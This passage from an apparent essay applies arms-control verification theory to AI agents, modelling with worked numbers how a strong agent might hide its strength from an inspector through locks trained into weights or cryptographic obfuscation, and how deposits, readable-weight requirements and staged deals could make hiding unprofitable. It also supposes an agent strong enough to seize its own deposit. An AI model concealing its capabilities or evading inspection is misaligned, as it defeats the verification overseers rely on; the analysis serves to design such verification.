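Secrecy can also have an honest motive. States seldom agree to limit weapons, although building them wastes resources that both sides could have kept. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this is because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without threatening its security, and often no form of monitoring does both. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an outlet on military affairs, applies this argument to AI agreements and warns that access granted to build trust may expose weaknesses that an adversary could exploit later.

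An inspector should be slow to treat a refusal to hand over weights as proof that an agent is hiding its strength, because a strong agent with a secret and a weak agent with an exploitable flaw both have reason to refuse. The unraveling argument, which infers the worst from an agent's silence, is sound only if honest agents could disclose safely.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) proposes judging a new technology by how it affects three things: what a state can observe on its own, how well the other side can show that it controls what it reveals, and how easily weapons can stay concealed. By these measures, sharing a copy of the weights is a poor way to verify an agent's strength. Outsiders can't see the weights unless the owner releases them, a released copy reveals everything about the bare model that its holder can extract, and cryptography may still conceal the ability the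 inspector was looking for. The owner could therefore give up all its other secrets and still fail to prove the one fact that matters to the bargain. Proofs of a score and tests at a neutral site give the owner more control because they reveal only the agreed result.

States sometimes accept intrusive inspection by rivals they distrust. In a later book on arms control, Vaynman finds that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can lead states that had expected deception to take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. Such agreements still need inspections that can detect violations, so the precedent is more encouraging for inspecting chips and training records than for inspecting obfuscated weights.

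### Making hidden strength unprofitable

In the preventive-attack game, hiding strength lowers a rival's payoff, so a clean report is some evidence of weakness even if no test can find a lock. But when the reduction is small, the report is less informative than one might expect. Suppose escaping attack adds 30 to a strong rival's payoff and hiding subtracts 3. If the inspector spared every weak-looking rival, all the strong ones would hide. Then 30 per cent of weak-looking rivals would be strong, and the inspector would attack them all, which would make hiding pointless.

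In the stable outcome, strong rivals hide 7 times in 12, so exactly 20 per cent of weak-looking rivals are strong and the inspector is indifferent about attacking them. It attacks 90 per cent of them. A strong rival that hides therefore has a one-in-ten chance of saving 30, and this expected gain of 3 equals the cost of hiding. Weak rivals face the same 90 per cent chance of attack. If hiding cost 24, the inspector would attack 20 per cent of weak-looking rivals, and hiding would stop entirely only if it cost 30 or more. Provably obfuscating a large model currently costs far more than that, but a presenter may be able to train a lock into its weights at quite a small cost.

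Refusing obfuscated weights also helps, because it pushes strong rivals to hide their strength in readable models, where an inspector has some chance of finding it. Suppose that reading and training the weights would expose 70 per cent of the strong players hidden in readable models, and that one honest weak rival in ten won't release readable weights and so fails the inspection. The 70 per cent is an assumption, since nobody has measured such a rate. A rival that passes is then strong with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.63), or 12.5 per cent, and the inspector doesn't attack it. The inspector's average loss falls from 10 to 7.3, but it still attacks one honest weak rival in ten.

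The inspector can also allow for some strong rivals being unable to hide perfectly. If half can, and inspection catches 90 per cent of the rest, the overall chance of finding hidden strength is 45 per cent, just above the 42 per cent required in the game. A weak agent's safety may therefore depend on what the inspector believes about the state of cryptography, which the agent can do little to influence.

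Other arrangements avoid the need for a ceiling. A seller who can't prove that a car has no hidden defect can promise to pay for repairs, and Grossman's 1981 paper dealt with such warranties as well as disclosure. Similarly, a presenter could deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if it ever showed more strength than it had declared. If using hidden strength would gain it 30, and others would notice nine times in ten, any deposit above 33.3 would make that use unprofitable, so the others could bargain without knowing whether the presenter is strong. A weak presenter would risk almost nothing. An agent that truly wins 30 games in 100 has less than a one in 10,000 chance of winning 50 by luck, so it would almost never incur a penalty that starts at 50 wins.

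The deposit must be more than the presenter could gain, and a weak agent may not own that much. The third party must also be able to protect the deposit from the presenter, since an agent strong enough to win decisively might seize it.

A deal can also limit the damage hidden strength could do. The inspector might hand over a disputed market in stages and stop at the first sign of unexpected ability. If this cut its loss to a strong rival from 50 to 30, it would attack only when the chance of strength exceeded 10/30, or one third. Its starting belief of 0.3 is below that, so it would not attack even without an inspection. Staged deals work only when hidden strength takes time to do its damage, because if a rival could win everything in a single move, the inspector would have no later stage to withhold.
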